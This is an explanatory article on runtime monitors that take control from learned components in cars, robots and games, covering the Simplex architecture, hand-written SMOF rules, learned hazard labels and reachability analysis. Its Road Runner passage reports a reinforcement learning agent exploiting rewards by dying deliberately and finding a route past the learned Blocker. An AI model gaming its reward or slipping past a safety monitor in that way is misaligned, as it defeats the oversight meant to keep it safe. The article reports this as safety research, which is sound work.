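# Runtime monitoring of learned components in safety-critical systems: hand-labelled safe states, learned hazard maps and the switch to a fail-safe mode

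## The monitor, the component it checks and the fail-safe mode

A runtime monitor is a part of a machine that checks another part during operation and can take control away from it. Engineers use runtime monitors in cars, aircraft, robots and medical devices. Much recent work concerns monitors for learned components, which are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. When the monitor classifies a situation as unsafe, it hands control to a fail-safe mode, a simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop. The monitor has no settled name in the literature. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists safety kernel, safety bag, checker, guardian agent and emergency layer among the terms in use.

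Every monitor needs situations labelled as safe or unsafe. Engineers can write the labels by hand, compute them from a model of the system, or learn them from data, and their choice largely determines how far anyone can trust the result.

### The control flow

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor first checks the input, such as a camera image. If the input passes, the learned component processes it and the vehicle acts on the output. If it fails, the fail-safe mode takes over. Shafaei, Kugele and Osman (2018), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, drew this flow for the part of a self-driving car that plans manoeuvres. They assumed that the designers know the right fail-safe action beforehand, whether slowing down, stopping or handing over to the human driver.

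One variant in the paper adds a second check after the component has produced its output and before the car acts on it. For example, a country's traffic rules may allow overtaking on one side only, and a network may not have learned this from its driving data. A written constraint on the output blocks the illegal manoeuvre whether or not the network has learned the rule. In another variant, the network has output classes for bad outcomes, such as leaving the road or crashing, and an output in one of those classes triggers the fail-safe mode. The paper also proposes learning how to label situations from a simulated agent that explores bad outcomes.

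### Why testing before deployment leaves a gap

A learned component needs a monitor because tests cannot show in advance that it will always behave well. Conventional software has a list of requirements to test against, but a neural network's requirements are implicit in its training data, as Shafaei and colleagues point out, and the data cover only some of the inputs that the system will meet. Critical situations tend to be the least represented because they are rare or too dangerous to record. More testing cannot close the gap completely. A camera image has so many possible values that, according to Ferreira and colleagues, nobody can validate a network over its whole operational design domain (the stated conditions, such as weather, place and speed, in which the system is meant to work).

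Conditions also change after training. A car trained on wide four-lane roads may have to drive on a narrow road with two-way traffic. A pedestrian detector trained on summer pictures may have to detect people in winter coats. Fog, snow, darkness or a failing sensor alters the image even when the scene stays the same. Ferreira and colleagues also describe a network that assigns each pixel of a street scene to one of a fixed set of categories. The set does not include "dog", so the network cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road.

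A classifier attaches a score to each answer, but a monitor that rejects answers with low scores can miss such failures. Networks often give wrong answers with high scores, particularly on out-of-distribution inputs, that is, inputs unlike those in the training data. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) attributes this to extrapolation, in which the network applies the patterns it has learned to a new input whether or not they fit.

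Learned components also make errors on familiar inputs. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the best model in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues mislabelled about 9 per cent of images, although the test images were of the same kind as the training set. Schotschneider and colleagues regard a monitor as an addition to testing, not a replacement for it, to cover the cases that the tests did not reach.

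### A car approaching an obstacle

In a simple braking problem, a car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. The gap between them is d, and the car's speed is v. The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the car can change v only as fast as its engine and brakes allow. The car crashes if d reaches zero while it is still moving. The learned component is a network that receives a camera image and decides whether to speed up, hold the speed or brake. The fail-safe mode brakes as hard as possible until the car stands still.

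The same problem fits on a grid small enough to follow every case by hand. The gap is now a whole number of cells from 0 to 5, and the speed is a whole number from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step, the speed stays the same or changes by one, within that range, and the gap then shrinks by the new speed. At a gap of 0 the car is directly in front of the obstacle, and a gap below 0 is a crash. Excluding crashes, there are 24 combinations of gap and speed.

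Suppose the gap is 5 and the speed is 2. If the car brakes, its speed falls to 1 and the gap to 4. If it brakes again, the speed is 0 and the gap stays at 4. If instead it holds its speed at 2, the gap falls to 3, then to 1, and then the car crashes.

### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

The state is the set of facts about the system and its surroundings that determine whether harm can follow, which here are the gap and the speed. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016), a presentation on safety rules for robots, divides states into three kinds. In a catastrophic state, the harm has happened. Warning states lie within a margin of the catastrophic ones, and the right intervention there still prevents the harm. The remaining states are safe.

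A gap of 3 at speed 3 is a warning state. Full braking takes the car to speed 2 and gap 1, then to speed 1 and gap 0, and then to a standstill just in front of the obstacle. If the car holds speed 3 for a single step, the gap is 0 and braking can no longer prevent a collision. With a gap of 5 at speed 1, the car can take any action for one step and still stop in time.

A few states on the grid fit none of the three kinds. At a gap of 2 and speed 3, the car has not crashed yet, but a crash is already certain, because full braking brings it to speed 2 and a gap of 0, and in the next step to speed 1 and a gap of −1. A monitor that first intervenes in such a state cannot prevent the crash, so it has to keep the car out of these states too.

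*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) divides states more loosely. In operational states the system does its work, mishap states involve damage or injury, and all other states are hazardous. Hazardous states can therefore include those with no safe way out. The paper does define the safety margin exactly. Where the state varies continuously, the margin is the smallest distance between an operational state and a mishap state, like the distance from a walker to the edge of a cliff. Where the state changes in steps, the margin is the smallest number of hazardous states between an operational state and a mishap. For example, a child-proof cap on a medicine bottle adds one state, the pushed-down cap, between a closed bottle and an open one.

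A monitor can err by accepting a dangerous situation (a missed hazard) or rejecting a harmless one (a false alarm). Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, define both errors for a monitor that looks ahead. Let D be the set of unsafe states and T a time limit. The monitor is a function F with F(x) = 1 if it predicts that the system can get from state x into D within time T, and F(x) = 0 otherwise. A missed hazard is a false negative, a state with F(x) = 0 from which the system can reach D within time T. A false alarm is a false positive, a state with F(x) = 1 from which it cannot.

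Which errors count as missed hazards or false alarms under this definition depends on how the model assumes the driver behaves and how many steps ahead, T, it looks. If the driver in the braking example may do anything, a crash is at most three steps away from each of the 24 states. Even from a standstill at a gap of 5, accelerating three times takes the car into the obstacle. With T set to three steps, every state would therefore be dangerous. If the model assumes that the driver always brakes, most states are harmless.

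A monitor can avoid missing hazards by rejecting everything, which keeps the car from ever moving, or avoid false alarms by accepting everything, which lets every hazard through. Masson therefore requires both safety and permissiveness, where permissiveness is how much of the system's useful behaviour the monitor allows.

### Checking the input, the state or the action

So far we have assumed that the monitor is given the gap and the speed. In a real car, what it can check depends on what its sensors provide. The input is what the learned component receives, here the camera image. The state is the gap and speed, which must be estimated from the image or from other sensors. The action is the change of speed that the component proposes.

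A check on the input alone compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too different. The check does not need to know the gap, but it also provides little information about it. A foggy image may fail even though the road is empty, and an ordinary image may pass when the obstacle is two cells ahead.

Checking the state is a more direct way to detect danger. For an industrial robot that must not hit people, Ferreira and colleagues give the rule of comparing the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. This rule is easy to write because the laser measures the relevant distance directly. They contrast it with emergency braking in a car, which should stop fully for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for another moving vehicle. A laser signal does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, and a car that stops for every object is of little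 use. A camera image contains the information needed to distinguish them, but only another learned component can extract it. According to the survey, traditional monitors often assume that the state estimate is correct, which they can no longer do when a neural network produces it.

On the grid, a perception error of one cell is enough to make a monitor with a correct rule fail. Suppose the car is at gap 2 and speed 2, perception reports a gap of 3, and the network proposes to hold the speed. The monitor predicts a gap of 1 at speed 2, from which the car can still stop, and accepts the action. The true gap falls to 0, and the car crashes on the next step even under full braking. If a true gap of 3 is instead reported as 2, the monitor brakes unnecessarily. Both the missed hazard and the false alarm result from the error in the reported gap.

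Finally, the monitor can check the proposed action by predicting the state it leads to. At gap 4 and speed 2, the state alone does not justify intervening, because only one of the three possible actions is fatal.

| Change of speed | New speed | New gap | Result if the car brakes from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| one more | 3 | 1 | crash in the next step |
| none | 2 | 2 | car stops with a gap of 1 |
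| one less | 1 | 3 | car stops with a gap of 3 |

A monitor that checks only the state must either reject this state, which blocks two harmless actions, or accept it, which allows the fatal one. A monitor that checks the action can block the fatal acceleration and allow the other two actions, but it needs a model that predicts the next state in addition to a good estimate of the current one.

Surveys of the field classify monitors by whether they observe the network's inputs, internal activations or outputs. The output may be a state estimate or an action, depending on the network's task. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks and recommend combining several.

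### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were using controllers they could not fully trust well before those controllers were neural networks. Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described the Simplex architecture in 1995, in response to factories keeping outdated software because changing it was too risky. In one story they tell, the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not help, because upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, and if the majority are upgraded and the new version has a bug, the system fails. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes an early application to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

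The solution was to run two different controllers side by side, a complex new one and a simple trusted one, and to judge the complex one by its effect on the plant rather than by whether its outputs match the simple one's. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked, and reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In a second demonstration, three computers monitored one another. Sha and colleagues reported that once a violation is detectable, the faulty computer loses control within twice the longest sampling period in the group. A margin between safe and catastrophic states has to be wide enough to cover such a delay.

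Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, set out the general principle. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) summarises it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Sha later illustrated it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They run the fast one under a time limit, allow it only to reorder the list, and check whether the result is in order, which takes little work. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

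Control is harder to check than sorting because there is often no way to tell whether a single command is correct. Sha therefore proposes testing the consequence of a command. The system may execute a doubtful command as long as the resulting state stays within the range that the trusted controller can stabilise. His practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope in which the secondary controller is stable.

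*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) puts the rule into a formula:

$$u_{\text{act}}(x) = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}}(x) & \text{if } \phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x) \in C_S \\ u_{\text{b}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the current state, u_des is the main controller's output, and u_b is the backup's action. The term with φ is the state predicted one time step ahead if the system carries out u_des, and C_S is the safe set. On the grid, C_S contains the states from which steady braking stops the car in time. At gap 4 and speed 2, the network's output is to accelerate. The predicted state, gap 1 at speed 3, is not in C_S, so the car brakes instead and reaches gap 3 at speed 1.

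The formula does not depend on how the main controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a human pilot, a neural network and complex control software as possible main controllers. Its example of a backup is the automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, which carries out a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and then pulling up. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer used a Simplex design on mobile robots to guard a controller that had learned by imitating examples. They report that the robots stayed safe under injected faults.

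Sha makes the guarantee conditional on proof that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults considered. The 1995 report also assumes that the controllers can observe the state of the plant. This is reasonable for a pendulum with a sensor, but much less so for a car that has to find the gap in a camera image.

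The architecture also doesn't specify how engineers should find C_S. If they include a state from which the backup fails, the system can crash even when every part works as designed. Leaving out states from which the backup would succeed restricts the complex controller more than necessary. Jäger and colleagues identify this second error as the main limit on Simplex designs, because the complex controller can operate only in states that the engineers can certify for the backup, and these may be far fewer than the backup could handle.

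## Labelling safe and unsafe states by hand

The Simplex rule needs a safe set, which engineers can write by hand. They choose the relevant quantities, set limits for them and decide what the monitor should do near each limit. SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, turns this work into a fixed procedure. The engineers supply the variables, the limits and the available interventions, and a program computes which intervention to use in each state. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) explains the procedure and applies it to two industrial robots.

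### From a hazard to a rule

The procedure starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers draw each of the robot's missions as a sequence of messages, such as "load the map" or "move to runway 1", and combine every message with guide words such as "no" or "other than". Each combination describes a deviation from the plan. For example, "load the map" combined with "other than" means that the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot may then plan a route through a prohibited area.

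The engineers compile a list of hazards from the deviations. For each hazard that a monitor could prevent, they write a safety invariant, a condition on observable variables that must always hold. A simple example is a speed limit, v < v_max. Any state that violates the invariant is catastrophic.

Next, the engineers divide each variable into intervals. For speed, interval 0 is well below the limit, interval 1 is within a margin just below it, and interval 2 is at or above it. They also specify which changes are physically possible. Speed can move by only one interval per step, because a vehicle cannot jump from slow to too fast. Interval 1 is the warning state, since it is the only non-catastrophic state with a direct transition to catastrophe. The program finds warning states automatically, but the engineers choose the interval boundaries.

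The margin has to be wide enough to avoid cases like gap 2 at speed 3 on the braking grid, where braking comes too late. SMOF therefore describes each intervention by its effect and the conditions for that effect. Braking removes the transition from interval 1 to interval 2 only if the speed has just entered interval 1. If the robot has already spent a step there, its speed may be just below the limit, and it may exceed the limit before the brakes take effect.

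The program then searches for a strategy, which assigns interventions to warning states. Masson writes the requirements in computation tree logic, a notation for statements about the possible futures of a system:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG(¬cata) | the system never enters a catastrophic state, whatever path it takes |
| EF(s) | at least one path from the initial state leads to s |
| AG(EF(s)) | from every state the system can reach, at least one path leads to s |

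The first formula expresses safety, and the other two express permissiveness. For every non-catastrophic state s, simple permissiveness requires EF(s) and universal permissiveness requires AG(EF(s)). A monitor whose emergency stop permanently disables the robot can satisfy simple permissiveness, because the robot could reach all its working states before the stop. It fails universal permissiveness, because the robot can never move again after the stop.

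The program finds a strategy by building up partial strategies and abandoning those that cannot succeed. It relies on NuSMV, a model checker, which is software that examines all reachable states of a model. For the speed limit, the only solution is to brake whenever the speed is in interval 1. LAAS-CNRS built the search because writing and checking such rules by hand in NuSMV can be tedious and error-prone.

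SMOF handles each invariant separately, so the engineers must check at the end that the rules do not conflict. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind gets too close. If both cars are too close, the rules require opposite actions.

### A robot that measures runway lights

Airports have to check the brightness of their runway lights regularly, usually between 1 and 4 in the morning. The French company Sterela was developing a robot for the job, a four-wheeled platform with a light sensor on an arm that sticks out to the right. The sensor passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. An operator supervises from the end of the runway but cannot see the robot in the dark.

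The hazard analysis covered 1,623 deviations and produced ten hazards. The monitor could address only four of them. Five became operating rules for people, such as having the control tower confirm which runway the robot may check, and the last was a matter for the robot's mechanical design. Masson derived these rules for the monitor:

| Invariant | Variables | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays below its speed limit | speed | brake when the speed enters the margin |
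| The robot does not move without communication | time since the connection failed, speed | stop as soon as the connection fails |
| The robot stays out of prohibited zones | distance to the zone, speed | stop when the distance enters the margin |
| The robot does not hit an obstacle | position and height of the obstacle, speed | stop for a high obstacle nearby; do not turn right towards a low one |

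The communication rule came from a change of plan. The robot was originally supposed to drive away by itself if an aircraft needed the runway for an emergency landing. To rely on that, the engineers would have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. Under the new plan, the operator fetches the robot and only needs to know where it is. The robot therefore stops if the connection fails, so that it stays at its last reported position.

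The search found no strategy for the rule on prohibited zones that was both safe and universally permissive. Once the monitor has stopped the robot near a zone, the robot's distance from the zone cannot change, so it can never return to the states further away. Masson relaxed the requirement to simple permissiveness and obtained the expected rule, but a person must move the robot away before it can continue.

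Collision avoidance was harder because the lamps the robot had to measure were also obstacles. The monitor could keep the robot safe using only a full stop, but the robot then stopped at every lamp and could not measure any. Its two original lasers, mounted low on the platform, could not distinguish a lamp from a person. Adding a third laser on the arm solved this. If a lower laser detects an object and the upper one does not, the object is low enough to pass under the sensor. The monitor also needed a new intervention, which keeps the robot from turning right, towards the lamps. It took several rounds of discussion to find one that Sterela's engineers could implement reliably.

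This first model treated the surroundings as a single obstacle at a single point and had 16 warning states. A more realistic model, with five zones that several obstacles could occupy at once, had 94. The search could not finish in a reasonable time on this model, and a faster version ended after four minutes without finding a solution. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the simpler model, and a check with NuSMV showed that it was safe and universally permissive, so the faster search had missed a solution. The check applies only to the model, in which, for example, low obstacles never move.

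Masson's second case, a Kuka factory robot, had similar problems. One invariant prohibits the robot from extending its arm while driving fast. If the monitor can only brake, the robot can never drive fast, even with its arm folded. The search found a solution once the monitor could also lock the arm. Another invariant prohibits tilting an open box too far. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. The remedies were to lock the gripper or to weaken the safety requirement and allow tilting in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short distance.

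According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, searches for strategies often fail because the standard permissiveness requirement is so demanding. A robot may not need every harmless state for its work. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* (2018) therefore bases the requirement on the robot's tasks, so the search can find more strategies. Someone then has to decide which abilities the robot can do without.

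### Where to draw the braking line

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the invariant is that the gap stays above zero while the car is moving. The difficult part is choosing the margin. Masson requires a worst-case analysis that includes the vehicle's dynamics and the time the monitor needs to detect the problem and react. If the car travels at speed v, brakes with deceleration a and starts braking after a delay t, it needs the distance

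$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car travels 10 m before braking and 40 m while braking, so the line between safe and unsafe lies at 50 m. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the braking distance grows to about 67 m and the line moves to about 77 m.

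| Speed | Line on a dry road | Line on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 22 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 77 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 165 m |

Suppose the engineers set the line at 50 m and the car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s in the rain. The monitor triggers at 50 m, and the car covers 10 m before it starts to brake. After another 40 m of braking at 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2·3·40) ≈ 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. The monitor worked as designed, but the 50 m line was too close to the obstacle for a wet road. Setting the line at 77 m would prevent this crash but cause false alarms on dry roads whenever the gap is between 50 and 77 m.

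Speed affects stopping distance even more than the road surface does. SMOF's invariants compare variables with fixed thresholds, so a single distance threshold for all speeds has to be long enough for the highest one. For a car that may drive at 30 m/s on dry roads, that threshold is 105 m, seven times what the car needs at 10 m/s. The engineers can reduce the excess by dividing speed into more intervals and giving each its own distance, but this adds states to the model. The runway robot avoids most of the problem because it is slow. With the car's dry-road braking and delay, a vehicle at 1.4 m/s would need less than a metre to stop.

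The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. For the runway robot, Sterela calculated the distance for obstacles approaching at up to 5 km/h, roughly a walking pace. Sterela could ignore faster obstacles because an operating rule bars other vehicles from the runway while the robot works. If someone breaks that rule, the margin may be too small.

### Constraints in an ontology and operating conditions

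A rule for wet roads needs a term for "wet road". Shafaei and colleagues propose defining such terms in an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A safety engineer writes the ontology during design and can take its main topics from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Software translates it into first-order logic, for example in the programming language Prolog, so that the monitor can test the network's inputs and outputs against the constraints. The braking rule could read:

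$$\forall x\,\forall y:\ \text{car}(x) \wedge \text{obstacle}(y) \wedge \text{gap}(x,y) < d_{\text{stop}}(x) \rightarrow \text{brake}(x)$$

Another rule would set the deceleration in d_stop to 3 m/s² when the road is wet. One such rule applies to every car and obstacle, so nobody has to list combinations of intervals. Shafaei and colleagues expect constraints of this kind to make problems easier to trace, since each violation can be traced to a specific rule that a person wrote, but they report no experiment. Perception errors are still a problem. If a camera network classifies a wet road as dry, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 50 m.

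The operational design domain can also serve as a coarse written safe set. If the domain includes only dry roads and speeds up to 20 m/s, a fixed boundary 50 m from a stationary obstacle is adequate. The monitor must then detect rain and trigger the fail-safe mode when the car leaves its domain. A car inside the domain can still be unsafe, for example if it is travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road and is 10 m from an obstacle.

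ISO 34503:2023 covers how to specify an operational design domain for automated driving. Fraunhofer IESE's *pioneering situation aware autonomy and safety* mentions time of day and illumination thresholds as typical conditions, but expresses doubt that the approach carries over well to off-road vehicles. Terrain varies in so many ways that even simple off-road environments need a vast set of rules, and engineers struggle to describe all the relevant properties.

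### Labelling examples and letting a network draw the line

People can often recognise a dangerous situation without being able to state a rule for it. They can then label examples, from which a network learns the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with programs learning to play Atari games through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

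A person watched a slowed-down game and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers defined a catastrophe in *Pong* as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in *Space Invaders* as shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner* as losing a life on the first level. They chose catastrophes that a player can still avoid at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. Each frame and proposed action became a training example, labelled by whether the person had blocked the action. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person.

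In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the players still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on players it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Players trained with a large penalty for each catastrophe but no Blocker kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In *Pong*, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites what a network has learned. This supports keeping the monitor in place after the player has learned to avoid the danger.

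Blocking worked less well in *Road Runner*, where players can learn to die at a particular moment because repeating the first level earns them more points than continuing to the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the player found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. The researchers presume that the Blocker misclassified this position because it was unusual. They searched the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without any monitor.

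Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method takes:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to a little over four hours. Once the player had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Labelling therefore takes longer as the system improves, which would make it hard to collect near-crashes from a car that already drives well. Saunders and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a player that seeks out catastrophes, possibly in a simulation.

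In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) produced the dangerous examples deliberately. Their learned component steered a car in a realistic racing game from screen images. A human instructor alternated between driving normally and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. Images with the car on the road and facing the right way were labelled 1, and all others −1. A safety network learned to score new images between −1 and 1. Whenever the score fell below a threshold, a second network took over the steering until the car was out of danger. This fail-safe mode was also a learned component, trained on about two hours of human driving.

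Hilleli and El-Yaniv counted accidents per 15,000 frames while the main network was learning:

| Stage of training | Without the safety network | With the safety network |
|---|---|---|
| first 3 rounds | 67 | 47 |
| rounds 39 to 120 | 44.5 | 23.3 |

The safety network prevented about a third of the accidents at the start and nearly half later on. By the end of training, the car could complete tracks without accidents with or without it. The task was also easier than ordinary driving. There was no other traffic, and a simple controller held the speed at 50 km/h, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states, unlike the braking line, did not have to change with speed.

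People's labels of dangerous situations can partly agree with written safety rules. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had people label simulated motorway situations as dangerous or harmless and trained a network on the answers. They used the network before deployment to guide a search for situations in which a driving program crashes. They then checked the crashes against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for safe driving. In one of their two set-ups, the typical crash sequence broke these rules in 32 per cent of its states when the network guided the search, compared with 21 per cent when the search used only the distance to the car ahead. The network had learned to recognise some of what the rules classify as danger, but the experiment does not show how well it would work as a monitor on the road.

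*UniIntervene++* (2026) states that robots that learn from human interventions still usually need a person to watch them and decide when to step in. The paper proposes a learned agent that takes over these decisions, with a human operator as the last safeguard.

### How far hand-labelling can go

The main advantage of written rules is that people can read and check them. For example, the rule that the runway robot must not turn right towards a low obstacle comes from the hazard of a collision. The hazard analysis lists the deviation behind this hazard, in which the robot fails to follow the line of lamps and may hit one. An engineer who doubts the rule can retrace these steps, and NuSMV can check the rule in every state of the model. With the *Road Runner* Blocker, by contrast, the researchers had to watch recordings and search through thousands of labels to find out what had gone wrong.

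This advantage shrinks as the number of variables grows. Even for the single-obstacle model of the runway robot, the program returned a list of 16 warning states that Masson had to simplify by hand to make it easy to read. Ten variables with ten intervals each give 10^10 combinations, which would take more than 300 years to label at one per second.

A rule such as v < v_max covers all values of the other nine variables at once, so nobody has to label the states one by one. Written rules work well when each hazard depends on only a few variables, and SMOF takes advantage of this by treating each invariant separately. But some hazards cannot be split up further. The runway robot's collision rule involved only five zones and the speed, yet it was too complex for the automatic search.

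The method fails completely with camera images. The images in the racing game experiment had 27,648 pixels (192 by 144), and no one can write useful intervals for their brightness. An obstacle can appear anywhere in the image, in any colour and light, so no single pixel value indicates danger. Saunders and colleagues reject hand-coded rules for complex settings with many kinds of accident, and researchers who developed crash prediction networks also criticise hand-picked limits.

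Defenders of written rules can reply that the monitor doesn't have to use the camera. Machin, one of the developers of SMOF, describes a monitor whose sensors, computation and means of intervening are all independent of the main controller. The learned component can then process images while the monitor applies a simple rule to a laser measurement. On the runway robot, lasers at two heights did a job that might otherwise have needed an image classifier.

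The reply depends on two conditions. Machin assumes that the monitor's sensors are perfect and relies on redundancy and testing to make this nearly true. The sensors must also measure the quantities used in the rule. Height was enough on a closed runway with few kinds of objects, but not for a car that must brake differently for pedestrians and vehicles. In the braking example, a laser can measure the gap and a wheel sensor the speed, so the monitor needs no camera for either. Neither sensor directly measures how slippery the road is, and at 20 m/s slipperiness moves the line between safe and unsafe states by 27 m.

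## Computing which states are unsafe from a model of the system

Engineers who write safety rules by hand have to choose the margins. If they have a model of how the system moves, a program can calculate the boundary between safe and unsafe states instead. Engineers must define "unsafe" exactly for this calculation, and the definition affects the result considerably.

### Three meanings of "unsafe"

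A state can be unsafe because it could lead to harm, because it will lead to harm if a particular controller keeps control of the system, or because no action can prevent harm any more.

Under the first definition, none of the 24 states on the braking grid is safe, because a driver who may do anything can crash from any of them. Now suppose the driver is a network that brakes when the gap is 2 or less and otherwise holds its speed. This network crashes from seven states: gap 0 at speed 2, and every gap at speed 3. At gap 5 and speed 3, for example, it holds its speed, reaches gap 2 and then brakes too late. A better driver could avoid the crash from three of these seven states by braking immediately, but no driver could avoid it from the other four.

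| Definition of "unsafe" | Unsafe states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| a crash is possible | 24 | 0 |
| a crash follows under this network | 7 | 17 |
| a crash is unavoidable | 4 | 20 |

A monitor that can take control away from the network should allow everything except states where it would be too late to intervene. It should therefore define unsafe states as those where harm is unavoidable, which *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes as failure that occurs "no matter what control actions are taken". This definition assumes that the fail-safe mode always takes the best available action. If it brakes only gently, the engineers have to calculate which states lead to a crash under gentle braking. The Simplex safe set C_S is likewise defined by what happens under the backup controller. On the grid, the fail-safe mode brakes as hard as possible,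 which is also the best action, so both calculations give the same four unsafe states.

### Working backwards from the crash

A program can find the unavoidable crashes by giving each state s a safety value V(s). *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) states the rule:

$$V(s) = \min\{\,h(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\,\}$$

The function h(s) gives the distance of state s from harm, which is negative once the harm has happened, and f(s,a) is the state that follows if the system takes action a in state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the smaller of h(s) and the highest value the system can reach in one step. This makes V(s) the closest the system comes to harm if it acts as well as possible from s onwards.

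On the grid, h is the gap. The program first sets V to the gap in every state, then applies the rule to all states until the values stop changing. The first pass gives negative values to gap 0 at speed 2 and to gaps 0 and 1 at speed 3, where even braking leads to a crash in the next step. The second pass adds gap 2 at speed 3, because braking there leads to gap 0 at speed 2, which already has a negative value. The third pass changes no values, so the program stops.

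| Speed | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A value of zero or more is the gap left after full braking, and a negative value gives the number of cells by which the car fails to stop in time. A car braking from speed v moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v−1)/2. A crash is therefore avoidable exactly when the gap is at least v(v−1)/2.

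For each action, the monitor can now look up the value of the resulting state and block the action if that value is negative, as it is for accelerating at gap 4 and speed 2. The table also provides the fail-safe action, which is the one that leads to the highest value. The engineers still had to define harm and describe how the car moves, but they didn't have to choose a margin.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

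Real gaps and speeds vary continuously, so a table cannot list them all. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous version of the backward calculation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a game between a controller, which steers the system away from harm, and a disturbance, which pushes it towards harm. The disturbance represents everything the controller cannot choose, such as wind, a slippery road or another pilot's decisions. It need not be a real opponent, but a controller that can cope with the worst disturbance can cope with any other.

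Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, write the value of a state x with time τ remaining as

$$V(\tau,x) = \sup_{u}\,\inf_{d}\,\min_{0\le s\le\tau} g(x(s))$$

where u is the controller's behaviour, d is the disturbance and g is the distance from harm. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force the system into harm within the time τ. For two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, harm includes every position in which they are closer than that. The tube also includes positions from which one aircraft cannot keep its distance if the other flies badly enough.

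To find V, a program solves this equation:

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - H(x,\nabla V),\ V - g(x)\Big\} = 0, \qquad H(x,p)=\max_{u}\min_{d}\ p\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

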